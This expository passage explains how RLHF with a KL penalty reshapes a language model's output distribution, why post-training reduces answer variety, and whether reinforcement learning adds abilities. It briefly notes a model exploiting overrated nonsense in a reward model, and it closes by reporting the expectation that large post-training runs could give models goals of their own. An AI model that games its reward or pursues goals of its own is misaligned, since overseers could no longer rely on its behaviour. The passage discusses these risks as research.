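Post-training can narrow a language model further by changing its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In mathematics and programming, automatic tests often supply the reward instead.

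If training maximised the reward alone, it would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, including any nonsense that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability for an answer y, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖p₀).

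To find its maximum, define

π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π*. This best model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

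The table works this out for three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1.

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.49 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.65 |

At β = 0.5 the bad answer becomes rare, and B stays ahead of C because it was more probable to begin with. At β = 0.05 the 0.1 difference in reward multiplies the odds of C over B by e², or 7.4. If the reward model had swapped their scores, B would have taken 0.92 of the probability. A weak penalty therefore turns small errors in the reward into large differences in behaviour.

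Dividing the objective by β shows its link to the VAE:

J/β = E_π[log exp(r(y)/β)] − KL(π‖p₀).

The VAE's objective, E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)), has the same form. The answer y corresponds to the latent variable z, the starting model to the prior, exp(r/β) to the decoder's likelihood, the trained model to the encoder, and log Z to log p(x). In both cases, the gap between the objective and the log term is a reverse KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this kind of reinforcement learning can therefore be viewed as Bayesian inference, with the reward as evidence about which answers to give.

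Guidance follows the same pattern, starting from p(x|c) and using log p(c|x) as the reward, with 1/β = s − 1. If the reward is the log-probability of the text itself, the optimum is p₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is temperature applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction of the change better than its size.

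### Loss of variety and some remedies

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, like lowering the temperature, reduced entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest models, it left the entropy too low. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped models handle unfamiliar prompts but made their answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did.

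Models from different companies have also become alike. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most replies compared time to a river, and nearly all the rest to a weaver. Users who ask a second model for a fresh idea may therefore get less variety than they expect.

The KL-regularised optimum does not require this narrowing. If two answers have the same reward, exp(r/β) multiplies both by the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. The narrowing must come from differences in reward or from imperfect training. For example, a model trained on its own samples gets no reward for a good answer it never produces. The reverse KL divergence also penalises the loss of rare alternatives only lightly, as in the two-peak example.

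Human preferences may cause the differences in reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward contains a term γ log p₀(y) as well as real quality. The optimum then contains p₀ to the power 1 + γ/β. If γ/β is 4 and three answers of equal quality start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they end at 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The paper suggests asking the model for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by the paper's measure, without retraining, which suggests that post-training had made the other answers less likely but had not removed them from the network.

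Developers can also strengthen the KL penalty or reward the model for giving varied answers. But some narrowing is deliberate, because a user with a medical question does not want the model to give each answer as often as people have written it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only reweights what a base model can already produce, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when k was large.

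Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a second in 2%, and that training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has improved reliability but reduced coverage, which is another loss of variety.

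Later work questioned how general this result is. With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. In ProRL (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that its base model could not, no matter how many attempts it made.

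The formula for the optimum allows both outcomes. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but the softmax gives every text some probability. If a correct answer starts with a probability of 10⁻¹² and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0, the optimum at β = 0.01 gives it nearly all the probability, because the reward multiplies its relative weight by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. However, a program would need about a trillion samples to find that answer once. Training can shorten the search by first reinforcing success on easier problems or useful intermediate steps, and after enough of this it becomes artificial to say that the ability was there from the start.

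Marks and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still understand very poorly how far post-training only brings out existing abilities. They cite two experiments from 2025 with conflicting results. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create abilities without any pretraining, as programs that mastered Go with no human games have shown.

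The more a model learns in post-training, the less reason there is to expect its behaviour to come from characters in the pretraining text, as the persona account holds. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to none of these characters. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide to behaviour, but this was an informal impression.
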